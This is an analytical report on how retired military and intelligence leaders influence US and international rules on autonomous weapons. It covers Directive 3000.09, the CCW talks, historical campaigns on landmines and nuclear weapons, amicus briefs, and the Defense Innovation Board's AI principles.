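# Retired military and intelligence leaders and the rules on AI weapons

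## The people, the rules in question and the channels of influence

Since about 2016, retired generals and admirals, former civilian heads of defence and former heads of intelligence agencies have taken a visible part in the debate over how armed forces may use artificial intelligence. They have sat on government commissions and advisory boards, signed court briefs and open letters, testified to legislators and joined the boards of companies that sell AI to the military. Some want firm limits on weapons that choose their own targets, while others oppose a treaty against such weapons and want armed forces to adopt AI faster because they expect rivals to do so regardless of any treaty.

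Both sides hope to shape norms, the shared expectations about what is acceptable, whether written into law, policy or contracts or simply observed. Very few of these norms are in statute so far. Most are in Pentagon policy, contract terms and diplomatic drafts, and a US defence secretary can change many of them with a signature.

### Three kinds of former leader

In this report, "retired officers" means retired generals and admirals of any grade. In the United States, regular officers who retire still receive military pay and remain subject to military law. Retired officers have a claim to be heard on AI weapons because of their command experience. They know how orders are passed along, how little time a crew has and how equipment fails, though few have any training in machine learning.

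Former civilian officials ran a defence ministry as secretary, minister or deputy. They wrote policy and approved budgets. They usually owed their posts to a political party, so opponents can more easily discount their views.

Former intelligence heads led agencies such as the CIA or the National Security Agency. They are most influential when they talk about what rivals are building, but outsiders are also least able to check what they say about this, because the evidence is secret.

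Some people fit more than one of these categories. Michael Hayden was a four-star Air Force general who directed both the NSA and the CIA. Jim Mattis was a Marine general before he became secretary of defense.

### What makes a weapon autonomous

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. This definition follows the Pentagon's policy, Directive 3000.09, whose current version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). No international forum has agreed on a definition (Congressional Research Service, 2026), so debates elsewhere rely heavily on the American one.

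A loitering munition is a small drone with a warhead that circles over an area before it dives. An operator might launch one towards a road where enemy tanks are moving. In one mode, the drone sends back video, its software marks everything that looks like a tank, and the operator picks one vehicle and orders the attack. The drone then steers itself into that vehicle. Under the directive, this is a semi-autonomous weapon because a person chose which tank to hit, even though software found and tracked the tanks and guided the strike.

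In another mode, the operator draws a box on a map, sets a time limit, loads the profile of a particular model of tank and launches the drone. The drone searches the box, finds a match and dives without anyone watching the video. This makes it an autonomous weapon under the directive's definitions, even though the operator chose the place, time and type of target. An operator can select a particular formation of enemy tanks as a "specific target group", but a model of tank is only a class.

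If the second mode also had a screen and an abort button, the drone would be an "operator-supervised autonomous weapon" under the directive. It would still count as autonomous because it attacks if the operator does nothing. When the dive takes four seconds, having to approve an attack is a very different job from being able to veto one.

All three versions have the same airframe and differ only in a software setting, so the Pentagon's review rules cover weapons that have both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes. The definition also doesn't require AI. A gun that fires by itself at incoming missiles based on a radar track can meet it.

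### Directive 3000.09 and the human judgment standard

Ashton Carter issued the directive as deputy secretary of defense in November 2012, and Kathleen Hicks approved the current text in the same post in January 2023. Its central requirement, the human judgment standard, is that designers must build these weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

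People on both sides often misdescribe that standard. It does not ban autonomous weapons or require anyone to approve each target. The glossary does not define "appropriate". People may exercise judgment early, when they choose the area, duration and target type, and officials who review a new weapon look for that judgment across the "planning and employment processes". The case for this looseness is that a ship's missile defence and a drone hunting trucks near a village need different amounts of human attention, so one fixed rule would be wrong for at least one of them. The case against it is that a commander who thinks hard once, at launch, can claim to have met the standard for everything the weapon does afterwards.

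The directive's firmer requirements are procedural. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The weapon needs a second approval before it reaches troops, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. The officials check, among other things, that the weapon will finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else break off or get new instructions. They also check that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly, and that lawyers have reviewed it.

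Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the review, as are operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles or drones by attacking equipment rather than people. The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". The directive does not cover cyber tools, mines or unarmed platforms.

Former leaders have no formal role in this process, so they have to influence it in other ways. A working group supports the three reviewers, and its members must be permanent government employees or active-duty service members.

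The 2023 revision of the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons systems kept much of the 2012 version. The 2012 definition, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, describes a weapon that acts without further intervention by "a human operator". The 2023 text has only "an operator", but its glossary defines an operator as a person, so the meaning did not change. Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, reported for the Pentagon's own news service that the revision also kept the duty to use these weapons with care and within the law of war. The additions included the working group and a link to five AI ethical principles that the department had adopted in 2020.

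A larger change may be under way. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to issue an updated directive and ordered a review every year after that. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the September 3 deadline, so the 2023 text remains the safest guide to the rules.

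The memorandum's published text does not repeat the phrase "human judgment". Trump tied the update to the chain of command, to reliable and controllable systems, and to faster adoption. A new directive could therefore keep the old standard or drop it.

Specialists disagree about how much to rewrite the directive's definitions. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues for tightening the existing terms because people use "semi-autonomous", "operator-supervised" and "agentic warfare" interchangeably. CSIS would go further and treat the whole kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. The difference matters for software that only recommends targets to a human, which falls outside the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon no matter how quickly the human approves them.

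NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes Congress's draft provisions for the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly defence policy law. They would put a human judgment requirement and some of the directive's testing rules into statute, and require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress. The bill does not specify what human judgment would involve, so it would make the standard harder to repeal but no clearer. A Senate panel approved rules of this kind in 2026, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

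The Pentagon is setting up a new command that would use these weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on December 2 that staff had near-term deadlines for this work, two months after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed the command.

### The January 2026 memo and "any lawful use"

Directive 3000.09 governs what the military does with its weapons, but there is a separate fight over what AI suppliers may forbid. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth sent senior commanders an AI strategy from the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. He wanted an "AI-first" force that would get the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

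In a passage on "responsible AI", Hegseth told the department to use models free of supplier policies "that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until July 8, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. That language lets the military use the product for anything the law allows and bars the supplier from setting its own limits. Defense One (2026) interpreted the strategy as counting responsible AI and ethical considerations among the "blockers" that Hegseth wanted removed.

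The best argument for the clause is that an elected government should make these decisions, not a software company, and that commanders cannot plan around a tool that its maker might switch off. Trump addressed the second concern in June, when he ordered agencies to make sure that no company could disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on. The counter-argument is that "lawful" is a weak limit, because no US statute bans autonomous weapons and the Pentagon writes the directive that restrains them. Once suppliers give up their own terms, most of the remaining limits are policies that the Pentagon can revise. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, refused to drop its safeguards against fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon retaliated in February and March 2026.

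In a less noticed clause of the January memo, Hegseth set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with power to waive "non-statutory requirements". The memo does not mention Directive 3000.09, and the board may never act on it, but the directive is a non-statutory requirement, so the memo's plain wording would allow the board to waive it.

### The Geneva talks

The international forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts particular weapons through five protocols. Its members work by consensus, so any member can block a decision. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, they agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons, held informal expert meetings from 2014 to 2016 and then set up a formal expert group. The members renewed the group's work in 2023, according to the Meeting of the High Contracting Parties to the CCW's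 *Final report* (2025). The group's task was to formulate "elements of an instrument" by the end of 2026, without deciding whether the instrument would be binding.

By December 2025 the GGE on LAWS had a working description of a lethal autonomous weapon. Its *Rolling text* (2025) describes one as a combination of weapons and technological components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention, which is close to the American definition. The agreement was provisional because the delegates had settled that nothing was final until everything was. The group adopted its last report by consensus on September 4, 2026, according to its chair's remarks in a published UN transcript of a later preparatory meeting.

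The treaty's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from November 16 to decide what came next. Stop Killer Robots (2026), the main campaign for a treaty, had counted over 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the fullest account of the week, though Løvold favours a treaty and parts of the account rest on corridor talk. Russia held up the agenda on Monday. A clear majority then backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, but over the following days delegates weakened it line by line to keep Russia and the United States in the talks. They changed "protocol" to "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At around two on Saturday morning the draft still contained the word "negotiate" and the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions", but Russia refused both.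 By half past three the states had agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) blamed the weak text on opposition from big arms producers such as the US and Russia, and said the text left open whether any future measure would bind states. Foulkes (2026), in *Killer robots*, also reported that the talks had failed to deliver binding rules. As of December 2026, then, no treaty specific to autonomous weapons exists and no state has a mandate to negotiate one in this forum. The general law of war still applies to these weapons.

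### How former leaders reach the decision-makers

A commission is a temporary body, usually created by Congress through a statute, that studies a problem and reports on it. The statute specifies who appoints the commissioners, typically the senior members of the relevant congressional committees and one or two cabinet secretaries. Commissioners generally count as government employees while they serve, so they file financial disclosures, but whether the public can see the disclosures depends on the commissioners' pay and the number of days they work.

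A federal advisory committee is a body of outside experts that advises an agency or the president. The agency head usually appoints the members and can usually dismiss them. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires the agency to publish a charter, balance the membership by viewpoint and announce meetings in advance. Meetings must be open to the public unless the agency has a legal ground for closing them, such as classified material. Subcommittees that report to the full committee can generally meet in private, and they do much of the drafting.

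An amicus brief is a written argument that someone outside a case files in court. Lawyers draft the brief and recruit signers, often through the signers' own networks. In federal appeals courts, a private filer must state whether a party's lawyers wrote any of the brief and whether outsiders paid for it. The rule does not require individual signers to list their directorships, consulting clients or shares.

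People who sign public letters have no duty to disclose their business ties. The organiser, often a campaign group, chooses whom to ask and how to describe them, and usually prefers "former director of the CIA" to "adviser to a drone company". The rules for congressional testimony are a little stricter. The committee's majority and minority invite the witnesses, and House rules require those from outside government to report related federal contracts and payments from foreign governments. The Senate has no such chamber-wide rule.

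Companies recruit retired leaders as directors, advisory panel members or consultants. Publicly traded companies must name their directors and report the directors' pay and holdings. Private companies, including many that make AI weapons, do not have to, and even publicly traded ones can usually avoid disclosing their consultants. Since 2018, a US law has barred retired three- and four-star officers from lobbying the Pentagon for two years, and one- and two-star officers for one, but they can still take company jobs during that time.

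### What part-time advisers must reveal, and to whom

Most former leaders on a US board serve as special government employees, a legal category for people who work for the government, paid or unpaid, for no more than 130 days in a year. They report their assets, sources of income, debts and outside positions on a confidential form, which the agency's ethics officials read but the public cannot see. They do not have to report the value of each holding, so even the ethics office may not know whether a stake is worth $2,000 or $2 million. Only advisers who work more than 60 days a year at senior pay file a public report. Some committee members serve as representatives of an industry or group, so these rules do not apply to them.

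Conflict-of-interest law makes it a crime for an adviser to take part in a "particular matter" that affects their own finances, such as a contract award, but broad policy that touches many different interests usually does not count as one. A board member with shares in an AI supplier would normally have to stay out of a discussion of that supplier's contract, but could help write principles for the whole department's use of AI. The appointing official can also waive a conflict in writing after judging that the government's need for the adviser's services outweighs it. The public can request the waiver, but people may not know to ask for it.

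Outsiders can usually learn who sat on a board and what it recommended, but seldom what the members owned, who else was paying them, or when a member withdrew from a discussion.

### Four tests of influence

A decision that a famous signatory wanted may have had other causes. Four tests help to determine whether the signature caused it.

Wording is the easiest evidence of influence to check. If a distinctive phrase or definition from the advice appears in the law, policy or contract, it probably came from the advice. Common phrases are not good evidence. The Pentagon has used "human judgment" since 2012, so the phrase's appearance in a 2026 bill doesn't show that anyone who asked for it in 2025 influenced the bill.

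Acknowledgment means that the decision-maker named the advice as a reason for the decision in a speech, preamble or ruling. Officials also thank advisers out of courtesy, and they like to cite retired admirals in support of decisions they had already made. An acknowledgment is stronger evidence of influence if making it had a downside for the official.

Advice can influence a rule only if it arrives while the text is still open to change, so timing can rule influence out but cannot prove it. Trump's June order, for example, created a 90-day window for influencing Directive 3000.09, and the yearly reviews should create others.

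The hardest test is whether the decision would probably have happened anyway. The evidence is indirect and comes from earlier drafts, what the same officials did on similar questions, and what other governments chose without the advice. This test matters most for people who argue against a ban. When a speaker wants no treaty and no treaty follows, the outcome matches the advice, but in Geneva a single Russian objection would have produced the same outcome without the speaker's advice.

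## Earlier campaigns and what experiments show about military endorsements

Retired officers signed appeals about weapons long before AI became a military question. The two best-known appeals of the 1990s, on landmines and on nuclear weapons, had famous signers, but they didn't get what they asked for. Retired officers had far more success when they took a position in a 2003 court case about university admissions.

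### The landmine letter of April 1996

On April 3, 1996, the *New York Times* published an open letter from retired US generals and one admiral asking President Clinton to lead efforts toward a "total and permanent international ban" on antipersonnel landmines. The most famous signer was Norman Schwarzkopf, who had commanded the coalition in the 1991 Gulf War. Others included David Jones, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and John Galvin, a former NATO supreme commander in Europe. Human Rights Watch's *In Its Own Words* (1997) also lists James Hollingsworth, describing him as a former commander of all US troops in Korea, where the Pentagon most wanted to keep its mines. *In Its Own Words* and The Independent's *Schwartzkopf calls for ban on mines* (1996) both count 15 signers, while Chester's *Influence and Outcome* (1999), a master's thesis by a US Army officer, counts 14.

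The Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation, an advocacy group that helped run the worldwide campaign for a ban, organised the letter. Chester reports that the foundation drafted it, and Human Rights Watch reports that the foundation paid for the full-page advertisement.

The officers made a military argument as well as a humanitarian one. They wrote that modern forces had so many other weapons that antipersonnel mines were "not essential" and a ban would not make troops less safe. The ban they supported did not cover antitank mines or Claymores, which a soldier sets off by hand. They also argued that it would not lead to bans on other weapons, because only antipersonnel mines went on killing indiscriminately long after a war had ended.

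The military was already reviewing its opposition to a ban when the letter appeared. General John Shalikashvili, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had ordered the review in March, and a Pentagon official quoted him as "inclined to eliminate all" such mines. Chester thinks the officers' main contribution was political cover, because Clinton could now answer the charge that a ban would betray American troops. But they also forced Shalikashvili either to defend the existing policy against some of the most respected members of his own profession, or to join them and lose credibility inside the government. He told the *Washington Post* that he too wanted the suffering to stop, but added: "I don't get paid to just look at it from that aspect." He also had to consider soldiers who might die on a future battlefield for lack of mines.

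Within two weeks the administration had united in defense of its position. On April 17 Defense Secretary William Perry said that removing the mines in Korea would lead to thousands of American and South Korean deaths if war came. The same day the Pentagon told Timothy Connolly, an official who had publicly called for a ban, to clear his desk by five o'clock.

In *Remarks on the Antipersonnel Landmines Initiative*, Clinton (1996) announced the outcome on May 16. He promised to seek a worldwide ban and ordered US forces to stop using "dumb" mines, which stay live until someone sets them off or clears them, except in Korea and for training. The Pentagon would destroy the rest, more than four million, by 1999. He kept the right to use "smart" mines, which destroy themselves within days, until a ban took effect. Clinton thanked Jones for attending.

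Chester calls this essentially no change to the status quo, which is a little harsh, since the Pentagon had destroyed 1.1 million dumb mines by the following summer. The final policy also had narrower exceptions than an April draft, which would have allowed dumb mines in the Persian Gulf region and for combat search and rescue. It's hard to credit the officers with that improvement, because Senator Patrick Leahy, the Red Cross, several allied governments and much of the press were also pushing for stricter limits. But the final policy dropped the draft's 2010 target date for giving up all antipersonnel mines, which weakened it.

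Electoral politics worked against them. Clinton had avoided service in Vietnam and was running against Bob Dole, a wounded veteran of the Second World War. In 1992, more than 300 retired admirals and generals had endorsed George H. W. Bush and called Clinton unfit to be commander in chief, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Retired Military Brass Back Bush*. Clinton therefore had reason to care more about avoiding an open quarrel with the serving chiefs than about the support of 15 retired officers.

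Other retired officers soon took the opposite side. Kozaryn (1997), in *Military Leaders Oppose Bill Outlawing Anti-personnel Land*, reported for the Pentagon's news service that 24 retired four-star generals had written to Clinton on July 21, 1997, to oppose a bill that would have stopped new deployments of antipersonnel mines from 2000. They included John Vessey, another former chairman of the Joint Chiefs, Alexander Haig, a former NATO commander and secretary of state, and six former Marine Corps commandants. Their best argument was that the bill treated smart and dumb mines alike, although smart mines stop working within months and so do not maim farmers years later. They also cited studies suggesting that US and allied casualties might rise by as much as 35 percent without smart mines.

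Supporters of a ban also had evidence from the battlefield. Human Rights Watch quoted Alfred Gray, a former Marine commandant, who said that US mines killed more Americans than anyone else and that US forces had "never killed more enemy with mines". Both groups had firsthand experience of mines, so a president could find a distinguished general to support either position.

In September 1997 Clinton refused to sign the treaty that 89 countries were about to adopt in Oslo, after negotiators rejected US requests for exceptions, above all for Korea. The Los Angeles Times article *Pentagon Prevails on Land Mines but Takes Heavy Fire* reported that the military had "truly dug in its heels", in an analyst's words, despite Schwarzkopf's support for a ban. The United States has never joined the treaty. In a memo of December 2, 2025 (Department of War, 2025), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed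 geographic limits on landmine use and let regional commanders authorise it, but kept the commitment not to use mines without a self-destruct mechanism. So the part of the 1996 policy that has lasted is the distinction between smart and dumb mines, which the 15 officers had not accepted.

Other governments are moving away from the Mine Ban Treaty too. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025, with Finland and Poland due to follow. All five cited Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

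### The nuclear statements of December 1996

On December 4, 1996, two retired American generals called for deep cuts in nuclear weapons and, ultimately, their complete elimination. Lee Butler had commanded the US strategic nuclear forces until 1994, and Andrew Goodpaster had been NATO's supreme commander. A larger group issued a statement the next day. Disarmament Diplomacy's *Over 60 retired military leaders call for nuclear weapons abolition* (1996) counted 61 signers from 17 countries. Eighteen were Russian. Galvin also signed, eight months after signing the landmine letter. The State of the World Forum, an international group Mikhail Gorbachev had helped start, published the second statement, according to the reference list of the review essay *Nuclear weapons* (1997).

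Both texts asked for less than the abolition of nuclear weapons, although supporters and critics often described them as calls for abolition. Butler and Goodpaster wanted warheads taken off alert and put into controlled storage, and arsenals reduced to the lowest levels that inspectors could verify. They conceded that nobody could yet tell if complete elimination would ever be possible. The international group asked the United States and Russia to cut to between 1,000 and 1,500 warheads each, and accepted that the nuclear powers would not agree to a timetable for abolition.

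The Clinton administration politely turned them down. A White House spokesman said on December 5 that nuclear deterrence would remain "the cornerstone" of US strategy for some time. *The Future of Nuclear Deterrence* (Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, 1997) records the fuller reply that Walter Slocombe, the Pentagon's under secretary for policy, gave at a hearing in February. He praised the two generals and said the United States had already promised eventual disarmament in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. But he argued that the country still needed to deter hostile states with chemical, biological or nuclear programmes, as well as Russia in case its reforms failed.

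Richard Perle, a senior Pentagon official under President Reagan, was much less polite. He argued that no inspectors could ever find every hidden warhead in a country the size of Russia, so an honest United States would disarm while others cheated. He told the senators that the signers' statement was "a political rather than a military utterance" because it rested on guesses about treaties, terrorists and the behaviour of hostile governments. He said officials should not give officers' views extra weight on such questions, least of all "when the stars are not on their uniforms but in their eyes". He also pointed out that two of the Russian signers led committees in a parliament that had not yet ratified START II, a treaty that would have cut both arsenals.

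Much of the international statement was political judgment, as Perle said, but the decision to keep the weapons was just as political. Perle, a civilian, was making the same kind of judgment. The officers also knew things that few civilians did. Butler had been responsible for the US nuclear war plan, and Perle himself called the strategy Butler inherited "ludicrous".

Goodpaster's testimony shows how much of a signer's views a joint statement can leave out. He told the committee in writing that nuclear weapons had been indispensable to NATO's success in the Cold War. Perle said Goodpaster had argued so persuasively for their usefulness that Perle wondered whether the general agreed with the joint statement he had signed.

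In *Military Officers Join Scientists in Abolition Campaign* (1997), Jeremy Stone, president of the pro-disarmament Federation of American Scientists, argued that neither scientists nor citizens could persuade governments to give up nuclear weapons until military officers urged it too. He may have been right that officers' support was necessary, but it was clearly not enough. As with landmines, other retired commanders disagreed. An editorial in Air & Space Forces Magazine answered Butler by quoting Russell Dougherty, another former head of Strategic Air Command, who found the thought of a disarmed United States facing a nuclear-armed rogue state "terrifying".

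The two countries later made large cuts, but the end of the Cold War had set those in motion before the statements. The New START treaty of 2010 limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, close to the officers' figure, though it did not count warheads in storage or shorter-range weapons. DW reported that the treaty expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) found that states are relying more on nuclear weapons, reversing decades of efforts to rely on them less.

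### The brief in Grutter v. Bollinger

In a 2003 Supreme Court case over whether the University of Michigan's law school could consider race in admissions, 29 former military and civilian leaders filed an amicus brief supporting the university. Julius Becton, a retired Army lieutenant general who had also signed the international nuclear statement, was listed first. Schwarzkopf and Shalikashvili, who had taken opposite sides on landmines, both signed. Joseph Reeder, a former under secretary of the Army, helped recruit the group, and lawyers at Sidley Austin drafted the brief.

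The signers wanted the court to let selective institutions keep considering race in admissions. They argued that in Vietnam, tension between a mostly white officer corps and the large numbers of Black soldiers it commanded had damaged discipline. The service academies and campus officer training programmes had since used race-conscious admissions to produce a more diverse corps. If the court banned the practice everywhere, the armed forces would have to stop using it too.

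This was awkward for the Bush administration, which opposed Michigan's policy but also ran the academies. Several justices raised the brief at oral argument, and Solicitor General Theodore Olson had to explain why the government disagreed with so many of its former commanders.

The court upheld the law school's policy by five votes to four. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor's majority opinion quoted the officers' view that a diverse officer corps was "essential to the military's ability to fulfill its principle mission". She also adopted their reasoning that it took "only a small step" to extend the same logic to other selective institutions. On two of the report's tests of influence, wording and acknowledgment, this evidence is much stronger than anything in the landmine or nuclear cases. It is less clear that the officers changed the result, because O'Connor relied heavily on a 1978 opinion by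 Justice Lewis Powell that had already accepted diversity as a reason to consider race, and she also cited briefs from large companies.

The officers here had several advantages that the 1996 signers lacked. They were describing the armed forces' own recruitment, which they had managed. They had to persuade only a few judges, who needed reasons for a written opinion, and no serving chief publicly contradicted the officers. But in 2023 the court ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina, although former military leaders had again filed in support of the practice. The court did not decide whether the military academies could use such admissions.

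### Officers' briefs on both sides

Retired officers' briefs have since become routine, and any side with good lawyers can obtain one. Two filings from 2025 show the range.

In June, President Trump sent National Guard troops and Marines to Los Angeles during protests over immigration raids, and California sued. Two former service secretaries and six retired four-star officers, including former CIA and NSA director Michael Hayden, backed the state in the *Brief of Amici Curiae Former U.S. Army and Navy Secretaries* (2025). Protect Democracy United, an advocacy group, and the law firm Hecker Fink represented them. The former leaders warned that the deployment would take the Guard away from wildfire duty, put troops into police work they had little training for, and draw the military into politics. They said little about whether it was legal. Four days after the filing, an appeals panel let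 Trump keep control of the Guard troops while the case went on.

The second filing supported Fluor, a defence contractor sued by Winston Hencely, an Army specialist who was badly wounded in a suicide bombing at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan. A Fluor subcontractor had employed the bomber. In the *Brief of Retired Senior Military Officers as Amici Curiae*, two retired lieutenant generals, Ricardo Sanchez and John Vines, and a retired lieutenant colonel, Damon Walsh, urged the Supreme Court to side with Fluor. Sanchez and Vines had held top commands in Iraq. The three officers argued that contractors now do so much of the work in war zones that lawsuits under state law would disrupt operations. By 2020, they noted, there were 3.7 contractors for every uniformed soldier in Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria.

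The signers of both briefs made the required declarations about authorship and funding. The biographies in the Fluor brief stop when each man left the Army, so a judge could not learn from them whether any of the three later worked for a contractor. The omission does not show that any of them did, but every brief of this kind has the same gap, including those retired officers filed in 2026 in Anthropic's case against the Pentagon.

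### What survey experiments have found

Judges and presidents are a small audience. Public letters also aim to move voters, and researchers have tested whether military endorsements can do that.

The best-known study is *Elite Military Cues and Public Opinion About the Use of Military Force* (2018), by James Golby, Peter Feaver and Kyle Dropp. They asked a national sample of Americans about sending US forces into conflicts abroad. They told some respondents, chosen at random, that senior military leaders supported the operation, told others that the leaders opposed it, and told the rest nothing about the leaders' views. Because the groups were random, differences between them can be attributed to what they were told. Military opposition lowered public support by about seven percentage points, while military backing raised it by only about three. Republicans responded most to the leaders'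 views.

The gap may exist because people expect generals to back a war, so they learn more when generals object. If the same holds for weapons, a retired general who warns against an autonomous weapon should sway more people than one who recommends it. But the experiment was about wars, and respondents heard that military leaders all agreed. In the landmine debate, 24 retired generals publicly disagreed with 15 others, and the public heard from both groups. The seven-point effect might be much smaller under those conditions. The experiment also measured opinions minutes after people read the cue, so it provides little evidence of how long the effect lasts.

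Endorsements of candidates seem to matter less. The same three researchers tested them in *Military Campaigns* (2012), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They told some respondents that most veterans and service members backed Barack Obama, and others that most backed Mitt Romney. The effect was small overall but larger among independents who paid little attention to foreign affairs, and the endorsement helped Obama more than Romney, perhaps because voters already assumed that the military leaned Republican.

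Election results are consistent with endorsements having a small effect, though they can't isolate that effect. Clinton won in 1992 although 300 retired officers endorsed George H. W. Bush. More than 100 backed Dole in 1996, according to the Dole Campaign's *Retired Generals and Admirals Campaign Endorsement News Conference* (1996), and Clinton won again.

Michael Robinson argues in *Dangerous Instrument* (2022) that polarisation has led Americans to judge military figures partly by whether they help their own party. A letter whose signers have all criticised the same president may therefore persuade mainly people who already agree with it.

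### Trust in the military

Former officers' influence depends on how much people trust the institution they served. In Gallup's June 2025 survey, 62 percent of Americans had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in the military. Only small business ranked higher, and Congress was at about 10 percent. But confidence in the military was down from 74 percent in 2018. The Ronald Reagan Institute's survey, which uses a stricter measure, found a steeper fall, from 70 percent with a great deal of confidence in 2018 to 45 percent in late 2021.

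In *Thanks for Your Service* (2023), Feaver argues that the public's high confidence in the military is partly hollow, because many people feel social pressure to express it and know little about the armed forces. People who tell a pollster that they trust generals may still ignore a general's advice on a complicated subject.

### The politicisation objection and the reply

Many officers think their retired colleagues should use their titles less. In 2016, after retired generals had spoken at both parties' conventions, Martin Dempsey, a retired Army general and former chairman of the Joint Chiefs, argued in a letter to the *Washington Post* that politicians should keep military leaders off the political stage. Voters don't clearly distinguish retired generals from serving ones, so a retired general's partisan speech can look like the military taking sides. Presidents may then wonder which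 party their current generals favour, and choose or distrust them accordingly.

Rewarding endorsements makes the problem worse. William Crowe, a retired admiral and former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, endorsed Bill Clinton in 1992 and later became his ambassador to Britain. He may have been an excellent choice, but serving officers could conclude that endorsing a candidate after they retire might help them get a government post.

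Letters about policy are less obviously partisan than convention speeches, but they also have drawbacks. In 1996 Shalikashvili had to argue in public with a former chairman and other retired commanders, who no longer had to answer for the consequences. Such disputes are also uneven because serving officers can't campaign against the president's policy. Those who agree with the retired signers have to keep quiet, while those who defend the policy may speak.

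That restriction is also the best argument for letting retired officers speak. Serving officers owe the president obedience and Congress honest testimony, but they can't organise a public campaign. If retired officers stay silent too, the public will hear about weapons mostly from officials defending a policy and companies selling a product. Few other people have commanded troops under fire, and nuclear planning and targeting are even harder to judge from outside because they are classified. The signers of the 2025 Los Angeles brief were trying to keep the military out of politics, which they could hardly have done without speaking publicly.

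The objection is strongest when officers use their rank to support a candidate or political predictions on which they have no special knowledge, and weaker when they describe what they have seen a weapon do. A retired commander can speak with authority about how much attention a crew can give to each target in combat, but has much less basis for predicting whether China would honour a treaty on autonomous weapons.

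## The Defense Innovation Board's AI principles, 2018 to 2020

Unlike signing a letter or a brief, sitting on an advisory board can give a former leader months inside the Pentagon and a chance to write text that officials later adopt. The Defense Innovation Board drafted five ethical principles for AI, which the Pentagon adopted with changes in February 2020. But the board's only retired admiral left more than a year before the board voted on the principles, and nobody who voted for them had been a general, an admiral, a defence secretary or an intelligence chief.

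### Who sat on the board

Ashton Carter set up the board in 2016, during his last year as secretary of defense, because he worried that the Pentagon's information technology was falling behind. It was a federal advisory committee, so it could only make recommendations. Carter recruited mainly from technology companies and universities, and Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, became the chair.

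The board had 13 members before the AI project began, according to Ferdinando's *Defense Innovation Board Approves Recommendations at Quarterly Meeting*. They included Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, the computer theorist Danny Hillis, the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, and executives from Instagram, Google and the defence contractor United Technologies. The only retired officer was Admiral William McRaven, who had led US Special Operations Command and was by then chancellor of the University of Texas System.

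McRaven left the board too early to affect the principles. The Pentagon asked for them in July 2018. On August 16 he published an article in the *Washington Post* attacking President Trump for revoking the security clearance of John Brennan, a former CIA director, and asked Trump to revoke McRaven's clearance too. He resigned from the board four days later. The Pentagon confirmed the resignation to CNN (2018) but gave no reason. The board held its first expert meeting on AI in January 2019.

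### The Maven protest and the Pentagon's request

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used image-recognition software to find objects of interest in drone video. *How Amazon and Silicon Valley Seduced the Pentagon* (Bandler, Tsui and Burke, 2019), an investigation for ProPublica and Fortune, reported that Google won a $17 million subcontract on it. A little over a year earlier, Schmidt and other board members had toured a drone operations centre in Nevada and seen dozens of people watching video feeds. One of the group remarked that software could do most of that work better. Schmidt declined to be interviewed, and a person close to the board said Schmidt had not known of his company's part in Maven.

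In the spring of 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against the contract, objecting that their work would help kill people. In June Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract, and it published AI principles that ruled out weapons. It later dropped out of the bidding for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract, but said it did so because the Pentagon should have split the work among several suppliers.

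The Pentagon needed commercial AI and the engineers who made it, so the protest threatened its supply of both. In *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines*, Klare (2019), who had attended one of the board's expert meetings, linked the request to the revolt at Google. Jim Mattis, a retired Marine general, made the request, but he was the sitting secretary of defense and so was not lobbying from outside. The Pentagon also faced pressure from Congress, which was working on a law, passed that August, telling a senior Pentagon official to develop ethical policies for AI. Even without the protest at Google, the Pentagon would probably have written some principles within a year or two.

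### How the board wrote the text

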